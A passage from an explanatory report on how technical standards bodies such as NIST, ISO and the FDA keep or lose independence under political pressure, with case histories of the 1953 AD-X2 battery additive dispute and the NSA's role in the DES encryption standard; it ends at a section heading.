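# How technical standards bodies have kept or lost independence under political pressure

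## What technical standards bodies do and how politicians can reach them

Technical standards bodies are public or private organisations that write technical specifications, test methods or guidance that other people rely on. They specify the pitch of a screw thread, the way a laboratory samples exhaust gas and the mathematics that protects a bank transfer. Most of this work attracts no political attention. But governments, intelligence services and firms have repeatedly tried to influence what these bodies write, because a standard can determine which cars a company may sell or whose encrypted messages a spy agency can read.

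### How a voluntary text becomes hard to refuse

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods, and that nobody is obliged to follow. A technical regulation covers the same subjects, but compliance is mandatory. A test method is a written procedure for obtaining a measurement. It specifies how to prepare the sample, which instrument to use, under what conditions, and how to calculate the result. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (US Office of Management and Budget, 2016) counts test methods as standards.

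The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, vaccines and much of the food supply, issues a great deal of guidance. The FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019) defines a guidance document as one that describes the agency's interpretation of, or policy on, a regulatory issue. Guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and the FDA accepts another approach if it satisfies the law. Companies still have good reason to follow guidance, which, according to the FDA's *Background* page on the subject, offers insight into approaches that may help them reach their regulatory goals.

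Governments give voluntary standards force first of all through purchasing. If a ministry buys only equipment that meets a standard, every supplier that wants the contract has to meet it. The Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must report its reasons. To qualify, a standards body has to admit all interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, publish its procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Each condition makes it harder for one company or ministry to write a standard alone.

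A regulator can also make a standard compulsory by citing its title and edition in a rule. Because a US rule cites a particular edition, a later revision does not change the legal requirement until the agency updates the reference, and under federal policy agencies should review such references only every three to five years. A flawed edition can therefore stay in force after the standards body has corrected it.

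Through trade law, an international standard can shape the law of a country that voted against it. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If a country's regulation departs from the standard and significantly affects trade, the country must notify the other members and take their comments into account.

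### Who owns, funds and appoints the main bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, is the US government's measurement laboratory and belongs to the Commerce Department. Under Title 15 of the US Code, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and for no fixed term. The director reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who appoints the staff. Most of NIST's funding comes from annual appropriations by Congress. In July, NIST (2026) announced its current director, Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University.

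The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-profit association under Swiss law, based in Geneva. It has 173 members, one national body per country. Full members have one vote each and elect most of the council that appoints the Secretary-General. According to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*, members provided three quarters of the organization's 2024 revenue of 49.9 million Swiss francs, partly through fees that rise with a country's income and trade and partly through royalties on the standards they sell.

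The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The President appoints its commissioner with the Senate's consent. Congress provides somewhat more than half of the agency's budget, and most of the rest comes from fees paid by companies whose products it reviews and oversees.

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. Any member state's authority can grant the approval, and the other states must accept it. EU institutions set the emissions limits, national governments appoint and oversee the authorities, and the carmaker pays for the tests.

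The US National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. It is part of the Defense Department, and Congress funds it through a largely secret budget. The President nominates its director, a senior military officer, for confirmation by the Senate. NSA mathematicians have advised NIST on encryption standards for decades.

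### The reading and the limit

Suppose the law lets a car emit 80 milligrams of a pollutant per kilometre, and a laboratory measures 150. Whether the limit should be 80 or 150 depends on how much illness people will tolerate, what a cleaner engine costs and who pays for it. Measurement can't settle that, so it is properly a matter for elected officials. A minister who raises the limit to 150 changes policy in public, where voters can object, but one who gets the laboratory to report 80 conceals that the car breaks the limit. The second is political editing, which means changing, withholding or ordering a technical finding or text for reasons other than the evidence.

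Existing law follows roughly the same division. The Office of Management and Budget lets regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, whatever standards they use to measure it. The World Trade Organization agreement allows each country to protect health and the environment at the level it considers appropriate, and lists scientific and technical information among the things to consider when assessing the risk.

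The division is much less clear when someone has to choose the test. Imagine that the same car emits 75 mg/km on a warm test bench at gentle speeds and 150 mg/km on a cold, hilly road. Both readings are accurate. If the limit is 80 mg/km, the choice of test determines whether the car passes, even though the limit and the readings stay the same. Either choice can be defended on technical grounds, because a bench test gives results that another laboratory can repeat, while a road test exposes the engine to conditions that drivers actually meet. Deciding how much repeatability to give up for realism is partly a judgement about whom the rule should protect.

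Measurement error raises a similar difficulty. If the instrument may be wrong by 10 mg/km, a car that reads just over the limit may actually comply. Passing such cars lets through some that exceed the limit, while failing them rejects some that comply. European officials faced a version of this choice when they set the conformity factor, the number by which they multiply an emissions limit to get the limit for the on-road test.

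Timing and reasons help distinguish policy from political editing. An official who chooses the bench test in advance and explains why has made a policy choice that others can challenge. Switching to the bench test because an important manufacturer has just failed on the road is an indirect way of editing the result. If the road test turned out to be faulty, though, the evidence would justify the switch. Such changes can also escape attention. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies that mainly empirical standards for units and for methods of measurement or testing will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors, but this advice suits a thermometer better than a driving test.

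An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what risks it poses. An evaluator might measure how often a model gives working help with a cyberattack, but deciding whether that rate is low enough for release means judging how much risk is acceptable.

NIST has made the same point about its own work. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony given to Congress on behalf of NIST in 2023, Tabassi said that accuracy measures alone cannot determine whether a system should be deployed, because the tolerance for error falls as the possible harm grows. NIST issues no regulations, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary.

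A laboratory faces more pressure when it tests named products than when it writes general methods, because a particular company wins or loses by the result. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, opposed having NIST evaluate specific AI systems for this reason, arguing that competing interests would have clear incentives to influence the outcome. The risk is real, but any useful product test carries it, and leaving the testing to developers would give the job to those with the most to gain from the result.

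### Six channels of pressure

Politicians influence standards bodies most directly by appointing and dismissing officials. The President chooses the heads of NIST and the FDA and can remove them, and the Secretary of Commerce has power over NIST's staff below the director. A dismissal also affects people who keep their jobs. When a Commerce Secretary demanded the resignation of the head of the National Bureau of Standards in 1953, during a dispute over a battery additive, his colleagues could see that an unwelcome test result might lose them their jobs too.

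Politicians can apply pressure less visibly through funding. Congress, for example, can shrink a NIST programme without mentioning its findings. Industry has similar leverage, since drug companies' fees support FDA reviews and carmakers pay European test laboratories. A large contributor to ISO could threaten to leave, though the statutes limit this tactic somewhat because a national body that withholds its dues can lose its vote.

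Publication clearance is a requirement that a superior office approve a document before its release. An office with this power can keep a report from influencing a decision, without falsifying anything, by holding it until the decision has been made. Outsiders who don't know the report exists seldom notice its absence. The NIST statute in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* allows the director to issue bulletins to the public, but that provision does not stop a Secretary from asking to read them first.

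Politicians can also narrow a body's remit. A body that may no longer study a risk will produce no awkward findings about it, even if its scientists remain honest about everything else. This kind of pressure is hard to guard against because setting an agency's tasks is a normal part of governing. Congress ordered NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework and could order it to stop. The Commerce Department redefined the work of its AI testing centre in 2025 when it removed the word "safety" from the centre's name.

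When a standards body decides by vote, controlling its membership and votes matters more than controlling any official. ISO's national bodies choose the experts who draft its standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member, says these experts may come from industry, government, laboratories or consumer groups, and that each national body should bring a consolidated national position to the committee. Many national bodies are part of government or hold a government mandate, while others are private, according to Environmental Expert's *International Organization for Standardization (ISO)*, a copy of ISO's membership manual. A ministry or company that fills enough national committees with allies can get a text approved without persuading any of the engineers who oppose it. Critics accused Microsoft of doing this in 2007, when ISO members voted on its document format.

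The last channel is dependence on another body's expertise, which works without any threat. A standards body that lacks specialists has to trust whoever supplies them. The NSA had no authority to dismiss anyone at NIST, but NIST relied on its cryptographers for a random number generator. Outside researchers later showed that the generator could contain a back door, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows a secret defeat an encryption system.

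### Independence in law and in practice

Legal independence is protection written into law or statutes, such as fixed terms, a body's own funding or limits on dismissal. Actual independence is the degree to which a body reaches and publishes its own technical conclusions in practice. The two can differ widely, and political scientists who have compared them find that legal protection does not guarantee independent conduct.

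ISO's 2026 statutes bar its Secretary-General from seeking or receiving instructions on how to do the job from any member or outside interest. But national delegations write the standards, and no equivalent clause stops a government from instructing its own delegates. The World Trade Organization agreement does protect technical experts. When a trade dispute depends on a technical question, the panel hearing it may appoint a group of experts who serve as individuals. Governments may not instruct them on the matter, and officials of the countries in dispute may not serve in the group.

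NIST has little of this protection. Its director has no fixed term and answers to a member of the cabinet. Yet McBride attributes the laboratory's success over more than a century to keeping politics out of science. McBride is an admirer, and the battery additive affair is a large exception, but a reputation for accurate measurement has plausibly protected NIST where the statute would not. Companies that depend on its calibrations have reason to object if someone tampers with the measurements.

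Many agencies also have internal policies on scientific integrity, which are easier to change than a statute. McKenzie (2026), in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*, reported that the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation had deleted references to the dangers of political interference from their policies. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that a 2025 executive order allows political appointees to evaluate alleged violations, a job that career integrity officers used to oversee. The group campaigns on the issue, but its objection to this arrangement is sound, because an appointee who owes the job to the administration is badly placed to rule on a complaint against it.

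### The democratic case for political control

There is a serious argument for giving politicians firm control of these bodies. Standards impose costs on people who had no say in who writes them. A minister who has to answer for dirty air or unsafe medicines should be able to replace a poor director, move money to a more urgent problem and reject the limit that experts prefer. Experts have interests too. Some work for the companies whose products they write standards for, and scientists may overrate the problems they study. A body that no elected politician can control may end up serving whoever pays for its experts, in which case independence causes the bias that political control would correct.

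This argument seems right for limits, budgets and priorities. It does not apply to findings, because voters need them to hold politicians accountable. Voters can judge a minister for allowing cars to emit 150 mg/km only if they know what the cars actually emit. A minister who also controls the measurements can escape the judgement that was supposed to justify political control.

Independence is hard to defend when it comes to choosing the test method, because a laboratory that decides by itself whether to test on the bench or on the road is making policy without a mandate. It is better for officials to make that choice openly, before the results are in, while the technical staff remain free to publish what each method would miss. Independent laboratories also make mistakes, and somebody has to be able to catch them, but this does not require giving a minister power over the text. NIST, for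 example, has by law a visiting committee of outside experts that reviews its work and can criticise a finding but cannot rewrite it.

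## The battery additive dispute at the National Bureau of Standards, 1948 to 1953

In March 1953 the US Commerce Secretary demanded the resignation of Allen Astin, director of the National Bureau of Standards, during a dispute over a car battery powder that the Bureau had found useless. Astin kept his post in the end, and the Bureau never changed its finding. The fullest account is *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. It draws on the Bureau's files and Senate hearings and is fairly candid about the Bureau's mistakes.

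Judging consumer goods was a tiny part of the Bureau's work. Its tests for agencies that policed trade, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of its budget. It generally tested a branded product only when another government agency asked, and the results belonged to that agency. The Bureau published its findings about classes of goods without naming brands.

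This policy had already failed once to prevent political interference. In December 1945 Edward Condon, then the director, wrote to two magazines to correct articles praising a waterproofing paint called Aquella, and the Bureau sent copies of the letter to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of would-be distributors, and in 1946 Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter. The Bureau then replaced it with a summary of its measurements that left out Condon's conclusion.

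### What the Bureau tested

Each cell of a lead-acid battery contains lead plates in dilute sulfuric acid. As the cell discharges, the active material on the plates turns into fine crystals of lead sulfate, and charging turns them back. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the crystals grow into a hard mass that is difficult to recharge. Mechanics called such a battery "sulfated". Alternating slow charges with discharges can often revive it.

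Sellers of battery additives claimed that their powders and liquids would prevent or cure sulfation. The Bureau had been testing these products since 1919 and had never found one that helped. To reduce its correspondence, it issued a general warning, *Battery Compounds and Solutions* (1931), which named no brands.

Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator, ran a company in Oakland, California, that sold an additive called AD-X2. In 1948 he objected that the Bureau's old warning condemned a product it had never examined. Merle Randall, an eminent retired chemist from the University of California, backed him. The Bureau replied that, by Randall's own description, AD-X2 was a mixture of sodium and magnesium sulfates, or Glauber's and Epsom salts, and that it had tested such mixtures many times. Senator William Knowland of California asked for a test, but Condon declined. George Vinal, who led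 the Bureau's battery work, nevertheless tested AD-X2 on his own initiative in January 1949 and told nobody outside the Bureau. The Federal Trade Commission formally requested tests in 1950.

Batteries differ in age and past treatment, so the Bureau compared treated and untreated cells within the same battery. The three cells of a six-volt car battery had the same history and went through the same charging, so if the staff treated two of them, a consistent difference from the third would point to the additive. For Circular 504 of January 1951, its main publication on the subject, the Bureau used five badly sulfated batteries and left one cell in each untreated. The circular also cited Army field data on 200 batteries, half of them new, with untreated ones for comparison. Neither the Bureau's tests nor the Army data showed any improvement.

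The laboratory evidence in the circular was thin by itself. Only one of the five batteries received AD-X2, while the others received a rival product or mixtures prepared by the Bureau. The case rested heavily on the Army's larger sample and on the chemical similarity of the powders. The Bureau then tested AD-X2 much more thoroughly, using 102 old batteries and 24 new ones, 378 cells in all, from March 1952 to May 1953.

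The most careful of these tests took place in June 1952. Astin, who had succeeded Condon, hoped to settle the matter by using a procedure that Ritchie had written. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), Ritchie approved 32 batteries as suitable. Astin and one helper from outside the battery laboratory used a table of random numbers to choose the half that would get the powder. Only Astin knew which batteries these were, so the staff who took the readings could not favour either group.

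The treated and untreated batteries delivered about the same total energy. In one part of the test the treated batteries delivered about 5 watt-hours more on average, well within an estimated standard error of 12, and in the other part they delivered slightly less. At 300 amperes, roughly the current needed to start an engine, the untreated batteries each delivered 6 to 7 watt-hours more, a small but statistically significant difference. Nine judges, including Ritchie, then inspected plates without knowing which had been in contact with AD-X2 and could not tell the two kinds apart.

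Ritchie rejected the result over how the batteries were charged. His procedure called for replacing some acid with water whenever the liquid's specific gravity, a measure of its density, rose above 1.280. The Bureau objected that the powder raised the reading, so the treated batteries would have received extra water, making the comparison unfair. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher limit of 1.325, but nobody had put the compromise in writing. Ritchie called the change "ruinous", although, according to the Bureau, he had never asked it to stop the test on those grounds.

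### Why "no benefit" was hard to defend

One good demonstration can establish that a product works, but a test that finds no benefit shows only that any benefit was too small to detect under the conditions tried, and someone can always propose other conditions. In a 1951 letter to Senator Herbert Lehman, the Bureau described how the objections of AD-X2's distributors had changed. They first complained that the Bureau had refused to test the product, then argued that laboratory tests meant nothing, and then accepted laboratory tests in general but not the Bureau's.

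Ritchie also had many satisfied customers, some of whom managed large vehicle fleets. They had probably seen weak batteries recover. The powder came with instructions to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly, all of which helps with or without an additive. A customer who treated every battery could not separate the effect of the powder from that of the care. Astin told the Senate that if the Bureau had treated all its batteries in June 1952 instead of half, it would have had the same experience as AD-X2's supporters.

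This explanation was awkward to give in public because it implied that experienced people had fooled themselves. Martin (2025) relates in *Political currents* that Edward Thye, the Republican chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, repeatedly argued that so many repeat buyers could not all be fools. Astin answered that the Bureau did not do market research and could not say why people bought the product. He also argued that laboratory tests are more practical than road tests because they control the variables that make comparisons on the road unclear. In Martin's view, the statistics that reassured scientists gave a sceptical layman something else to dispute.

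The Bureau's refusal to run a field trial was scientifically reasonable but probably a tactical mistake. Astin himself described a convincing trial to Thye, in which half the batteries in a fleet would get the powder and both halves would do the same work and be checked every month. But such a trial might have changed few minds, since the Army's figures from batteries in service had not satisfied Ritchie. In 1953, at the request of an outside review committee, the Bureau began a long-term test by adding the powder to three of six cells in its own power supply. After ten and a half years of routine service, the treated cells had on average 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Three cells are a very small sample, but the result does not support the idea that the benefits would appear with time.

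### From senators' letters to the director's resignation

In August 1951 Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators. Twenty-eight senators and one congressman sent the Bureau forty letters between July and December 1951. According to NIST, the senators passed on letters from constituents, and the Bureau's replies went back to Ritchie by the same route. Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025), a popular retelling, instead has the 28 senators denouncing the Bureau's results. The campaign did not change the finding, but it took up so much of the battery staff's time that they wrote a standard memorandum to send in reply.

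Ritchie found a more useful ally in Blake O'Connor, who worked for Thye's committee. At O'Connor's request, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran its own tests, and in December 1952 the committee issued a press release presenting the results as proof that AD-X2 was valuable. The release left out a comment by James Beattie, one of the MIT scientists, that he could not connect the observed effects with any benefit in normal use. The Bureau tried to reproduce eight of MIT's findings and confirmed one, which was that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in acid far weaker than a working battery contains.

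The Post Office had held a hearing on whether Ritchie was using the mail to defraud customers, and on 24 February 1953 it began returning letters addressed to him, stamped "Fraudulent". By then Dwight Eisenhower had become President on a platform friendly to business, and his new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, was interested in the case. Weeks had been a director of a company that paid $1,300 for a replacement battery before AD-X2's promoters got the old one working again. He and Thye asked the Postmaster General to withdraw the fraud order, which was suspended after three days.

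Weeks gave the wider inquiry to Craig Sheaffer, an assistant secretary and former head of a pen company, who worked closely with Ritchie. Astin tried to meet with Weeks but could not. He then wrote to propose that the Bureau's visiting committee and the National Academy of Sciences examine both the Bureau's operations and its battery work, but Weeks did not reply.

The department soon began to restrict the Bureau's publications. In February the Bureau sent its analysis of the MIT results to the House committee that oversaw it without telling Sheaffer, who was furious and impounded the remaining copies. On 4 March he ordered the Bureau to stop giving out any information on battery additives. People who inquired received a form letter saying that the department was studying the question. Within days the department's head of publications telephoned and told the Bureau to burn every copy of Circular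 504. The Bureau persuaded the department to impound them instead, and the chief of its photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case somebody destroyed the originals.

Halting the circular was political editing. A department may reasonably pause a publication while it checks a serious complaint, but Sheaffer had no controlled experiment that contradicted the circular on normal battery use. Testimonials and the number of satisfied customers had persuaded him.

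On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. The law allowed this, but no administration had asked a Bureau director to resign before. Astin agreed at once, reasoning that a director could not do the job without the Secretary's support. In April the department extended its control of publications beyond batteries, requiring advance approval of new projects in several Bureau series, including those for circulars, handbooks and applied mathematics. The Bureau's full report on AD-X2, dated 16 April, carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it.

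### Weeks's case against the Bureau

Weeks told the Senate committee on 31 March that the Bureau was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products, but its findings could lead the Federal Trade Commission to stop a firm's advertising and the Post Office to cut off its mail. If the Bureau made a mistake, he said, a small company faced "the vast power of the United States Government" and usually could not afford the experts to fight back. When Senator Homer Ferguson later pressed Astin on the same point, Astin replied that the Bureau found facts and other agencies did the regulating. This was true, but it did not help a company that had no practical way of contesting the Bureau's findings.

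The record supports much of this complaint. The Bureau dismissed AD-X2 along with the rest of its class before testing it, then tested it in secret. When Ritchie asked for details of the tests done for the two regulators, the Bureau refused because the results belonged to the regulators. The Bureau also worked closely with one of his opponents, the National Better Business Bureau, a business-supported group that campaigned against false advertising. In 1948 Vinal asked the group whether he should issue a new circular. In 1950 Condon set aside the Bureau's usual practice and let the group name AD-X2 in a bulletin, which had a circulation of 50,000 copies. Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 during 1951, after Circular 504 appeared.

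Weeks also had a sound argument about the fraud order. He said he did not see how there could be fraud without an intention to deceive. That was a legal question, and testing the additive could not show whether Ritchie had meant to deceive, since he could have believed in it even if it was useless.

These objections justify giving a manufacturer the data, a chance to reply and an independent retest. Weeks promised an outside review of the Bureau and new tests of AD-X2, including field tests, but carried out only the review. His argument did not require him to remove the director before the review began. He also told the senators that, as a practical man, he thought the Bureau was not objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place". The remark damaged him badly because he was treating sales as evidence of whether the additive worked.

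### How the dismissal came undone

On the morning of Weeks's testimony, Drew Pearson's column in the *Washington Post* and some 300 other newspapers reported that Astin had lost his job through influence. Many reporters who had told the story as a small inventor's fight against a giant agency now took Astin's side, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). Three days later, Bureau employees arriving for work found two dozen carnations at the gate with a card in Astin's memory, according to History Today's *AD-X2*.

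Scientific societies also protested, though many physicists were uneasy about doing so. A colleague told Enrico Fermi, the president of the American Physical Society, that the task was to stay out of politics while objecting to political judgements of scientific merit. The society's council declared on 1 May that scientists must not slant their conclusions under pressure.

The staff had more leverage than the societies. About 400 threatened to resign, and many could easily have found better-paid work in industry. Defence research made up 85 percent of the Bureau's programme, so the threat alarmed people who had no interest in batteries. The head of the Bureau's weapons work, W. S. Hinman, warned in a memorandum of 13 April that disruption in just one area would set back the country's guided missile programme. He expected the weapons divisions to become useless within a year unless somebody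 resolved the affair fairly and openly.

Weeks also needed help from the people he had offended, including the Bureau's visiting committee. The committee, created by the Bureau's founding law, inspected the Bureau each year and reported to the Secretary on its scientific work and equipment. It would be called on again in 2014 to review NIST's work on encryption. It had no power to stop a dismissal, and only one of its five members in 1953 knew of Astin's before the newspapers reported it. Martin found that the members had doubts about Astin and at first considered using the uproar to install someone they preferred, but they united once they saw what was at stake.

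One of the five, Detlev Bronk, was also president of the National Academy of Sciences. Weeks wanted the Academy to review the Bureau's handling of AD-X2, and Bronk refused unless Astin stayed at least temporarily. Without Bronk, Weeks could not get the respected outside review he had promised the Senate. On 17 April, a day before Astin's resignation took effect, Weeks announced that Astin would stay temporarily, but insisted this was not a permanent reappointment. Distillations attributes the retreat to an order from Eisenhower, but NIST's much more detailed history records no such order, and Bronk's condition explains the timing well enough.

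Secretary Weeks later asked the visiting committee for a list of possible directors, and it unanimously urged him to keep Astin. On 21 August, Weeks made Astin's reinstatement permanent. He also moved the Bureau from Sheaffer's supervision to that of James Worthy, an assistant secretary who had opposed the dismissal, and Sheaffer resigned the next month. Schooley, in *Allen V. Astin*, gives much of the credit to Astin's calm manner, which evidently changed Weeks's opinion of him. Astin's manner probably did help make the reinstatement permanent, but Weeks had already backed down in April, before Astin testified.

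### What the review committees found and what stayed lost

The Academy's committee, led by the retired General Electric executive Zay Jeffries, reported on 30 October 1953. It called the Bureau's battery testing excellent and judged the evidence sufficient to support the Bureau's view that AD-X2 had no merit, according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). It recommended that the Bureau do no further tests of the product's merit.

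A separate committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and a member of the visiting committee, examined the Bureau as a whole. It found that weapons work had grown too large and called the decline of basic research since 1950 "tragic". The department followed its advice and transferred about 2,000 people in the weapons divisions to the Army and Navy in September 1953. The transfer let the Bureau concentrate on measurement, but the Bureau also lost the weapons work that had made the threatened resignations so alarming in Washington.

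Kelly's committee also proposed that scientific societies appoint advisory panels to review each part of the Bureau every year, and the Bureau quickly arranged this. To protect the Bureau from political pressure, the committee recommended that the Secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy on commercial product tests. The Bureau later stopped doing these tests, which removed an obvious source of trouble but deprived buyers and regulators of findings they had used.

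The Bureau never fully recovered its freedom to publish on batteries. It had stored Circular 504 and its other reports on additives in an attic, and as far as NIST can determine, the department never lifted the ban on distributing them. According to APS News, Weeks never officially accepted that the Bureau was right about AD-X2. Someone who wrote to Washington for advice on additives could therefore have been worse off after Astin's victory than before the dispute.

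The Post Office cancelled its fraud order on 20 August 1953, citing disagreement about the product and insufficient proof that Ritchie had meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission charged him with false advertising in 1954 and took evidence from users in thirteen cities. Its hearing examiner decided that their testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and in May 1956 the full commission dismissed the complaint. Ritchie then advertised that the government had tested and approved AD-X2, and in 1960 the commission ordered him to stop. He also sued the government for $2.4 million but asked for a dismissal after seeing its case, and the suit ended in 1961.

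Historians differ over who won. NIST says both sides won in a sense, because Ritchie kept his business and Astin emerged stronger than any other director. It also suggests that the regulators may have been right to let Ritchie keep selling, because customers bought good instructions along with the powder. This view is generous to Ritchie, who credited the powder with the results. Martin sees a political and institutional victory for scientists, who won control of their institution without persuading the government that they were right about the additive. His reading fits the record better, because the senators did not settle whether AD-X2 worked and both regulators dropped their cases even as Astin returned to his post.

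Martin also credits the affair with helping to secure seventy years of considerable autonomy for federal science. If so, custom and fear of another uproar protected that autonomy. Congress passed no law to protect the Bureau's director from dismissal, and the head of the government's AI testing centre had no such legal protection in 2026.

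## US encryption standards from DES to AES, 1973 to 2001

When the National Bureau of Standards set out to write an encryption standard in 1973, it had little expertise in the subject, unlike in the battery dispute, where its staff knew more than the officials who put pressure on them. The Bureau asked for help from the NSA, which knew a great deal about ciphers and also wanted to read other people's encrypted messages.

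### Blocks, keys and guessing

A block cipher scrambles text in pieces of fixed length, using a secret number called the key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the Bureau adopted in 1977, turns each 64 bits (zeros or ones) of text into 64 bits of apparent nonsense, and anyone with the same key can reverse the process. The method is public, so secrecy depends on the key.

An attacker can always try one key after another until the text makes sense. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. DES keys have 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion of them. In 1998 a specially built machine found a DES key in 56 hours. US rules long limited exported products to keys of at most 40 bits, and at that speed a 40-bit key would have lasted about three seconds. A 64-bit key would have lasted about 20 months, and a 128-bit key about 30 billion billion years.

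A long key does not protect a cipher if its structure allows an attack faster than trying every key. Key length is easy to check, but finding such an attack takes expertise that few people outside intelligence agencies had in the 1970s.

### How DES got its key and its tables

The Bureau asked for designs in May 1973, received few, and asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a cipher based on Lucifer, which its researcher Horst Feistel had developed. The company had supplied Lucifer to Lloyds Bank to protect cash machines.

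The NSA judged the entries and also helped develop IBM's cipher. According to its declassified internal history, the agency had begun its own design when an official discovered that Walter Tuchman's team at IBM was adapting Lucifer. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the cipher with him. Its scientists also moved back and forth between the agency and the Bureau, and in the history's words the NSA "unquestionably exercised an influential role in the algorithm".

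The National Security Agency (NSA) had mixed motives for helping with DES. Some of its staff thought that protecting American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones. After the agency decided to take part, officials discussed how to limit the damage to its intelligence gathering. They considered that a single influential standard might drive out competitors and leave the agency fewer ciphers to deal with. The NSA's internal history then mentions a compromise on a 56-bit key, but the lines just before that are redacted. If the agency argued for a shorter key so that it could still read messages, then the National Bureau of Standards presented a political decision to the public as a judgement about security.

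Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie objected that the DES key was too short, and others alleged that the NSA had planted a back door in the cipher's internal tables. The Bureau held two workshops in 1976 to answer these criticisms. At the first, its officials said that trying every key on the Bureau's existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that $10 million to $12 million would buy a machine that could do it in six months to ten years. One participant predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

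*Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) reported on the second meeting, which dealt with the cipher's mathematics. Participants found no flaw but complained that they could not examine the cipher fully because IBM would not disclose all its design rules. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it to keep some of them secret.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported a staff inquiry's finding that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES, although it had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. The inquiry also found that IBM had made all the decisions itself. Most of the scientists the staff consulted thought DES more than adequate for five to ten years. Few sceptics accepted the findings, which they could not check because the full study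 remained classified.

The committee also found that the government had not harassed researchers in the field, but the NSA's history describes the agency as having "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", for example by treating academic papers as arms exports. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society to warn that some papers at a forthcoming conference might need government approval. According to both accounts, Meyer acted without orders, although the idea already had support inside the agency.

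### What the tables concealed

DES scrambles each block in sixteen rounds. In every round it looks up parts of the text in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Everything else in the cipher is linear, so if the tables were badly chosen, an attacker could break it with simple algebra.

Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages, m and m′, that differ in a known way. Before each table lookup, DES combines the text with key bits k by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. When the attacker compares the two inputs to a table, the key cancels out:

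(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

The attacker therefore knows how the inputs differ without knowing either input. If a table turns a particular input difference into the same output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict the differences from round to round. The attacker can then use pairs of messages that fit the prediction to work out parts of the key.

DES resisted this attack surprisingly well because its designers at IBM had known about the method, which they called the "T attack", by 1974. Coppersmith, who helped design the tables, described their precautions in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). One rule was that, for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference. Even the attacker's most promising pattern had only a 35 in 8,192 chance of surviving two rounds.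 The attack has to follow the pattern through twelve rounds, or six two-round steps, which takes about (8,192/35)⁶ messages. The attacker must choose all of these roughly 160 trillion messages and have them encrypted on a machine that holds the secret key.

IBM had kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and given up a US advantage over other countries. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against his rules. His account does not establish how much of the tables' strength came from the NSA, since he credits the design to IBM and says only that the agency gave technical advice. IBM's team had only partly anticipated linear cryptanalysis, a later attack by Mitsuru Matsui, and a stricter rule would have made DES more resistant to it.

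The weak part of DES was its key. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021), a history by the former NIST official who led the replacement of DES, reports that thousands of volunteers' computers found a DES key in 96 days in 1997. In 1998, Deep Crack, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a civil liberties group) and two companies, needed just over two days. The Senate's experts had been right about the first ten years, but the standard lasted much longer. The Bureau had promised to review DES every five years, and companies that had already installed it tended to support keeping it. NIST renewed it in 1993 and only in 1999 said that it could no longer support ordinary DES for many uses.

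The secret consultations produced strong tables but a key that was too short to last. Critics could see that the key was too short by calculating how long it would take to try every key. The changes to the tables were sound, but for about fifteen years they looked like sabotage because the NSA's secrecy kept critics from knowing whether the changes were meant to protect users or betray them.

### A law that put civilians in charge

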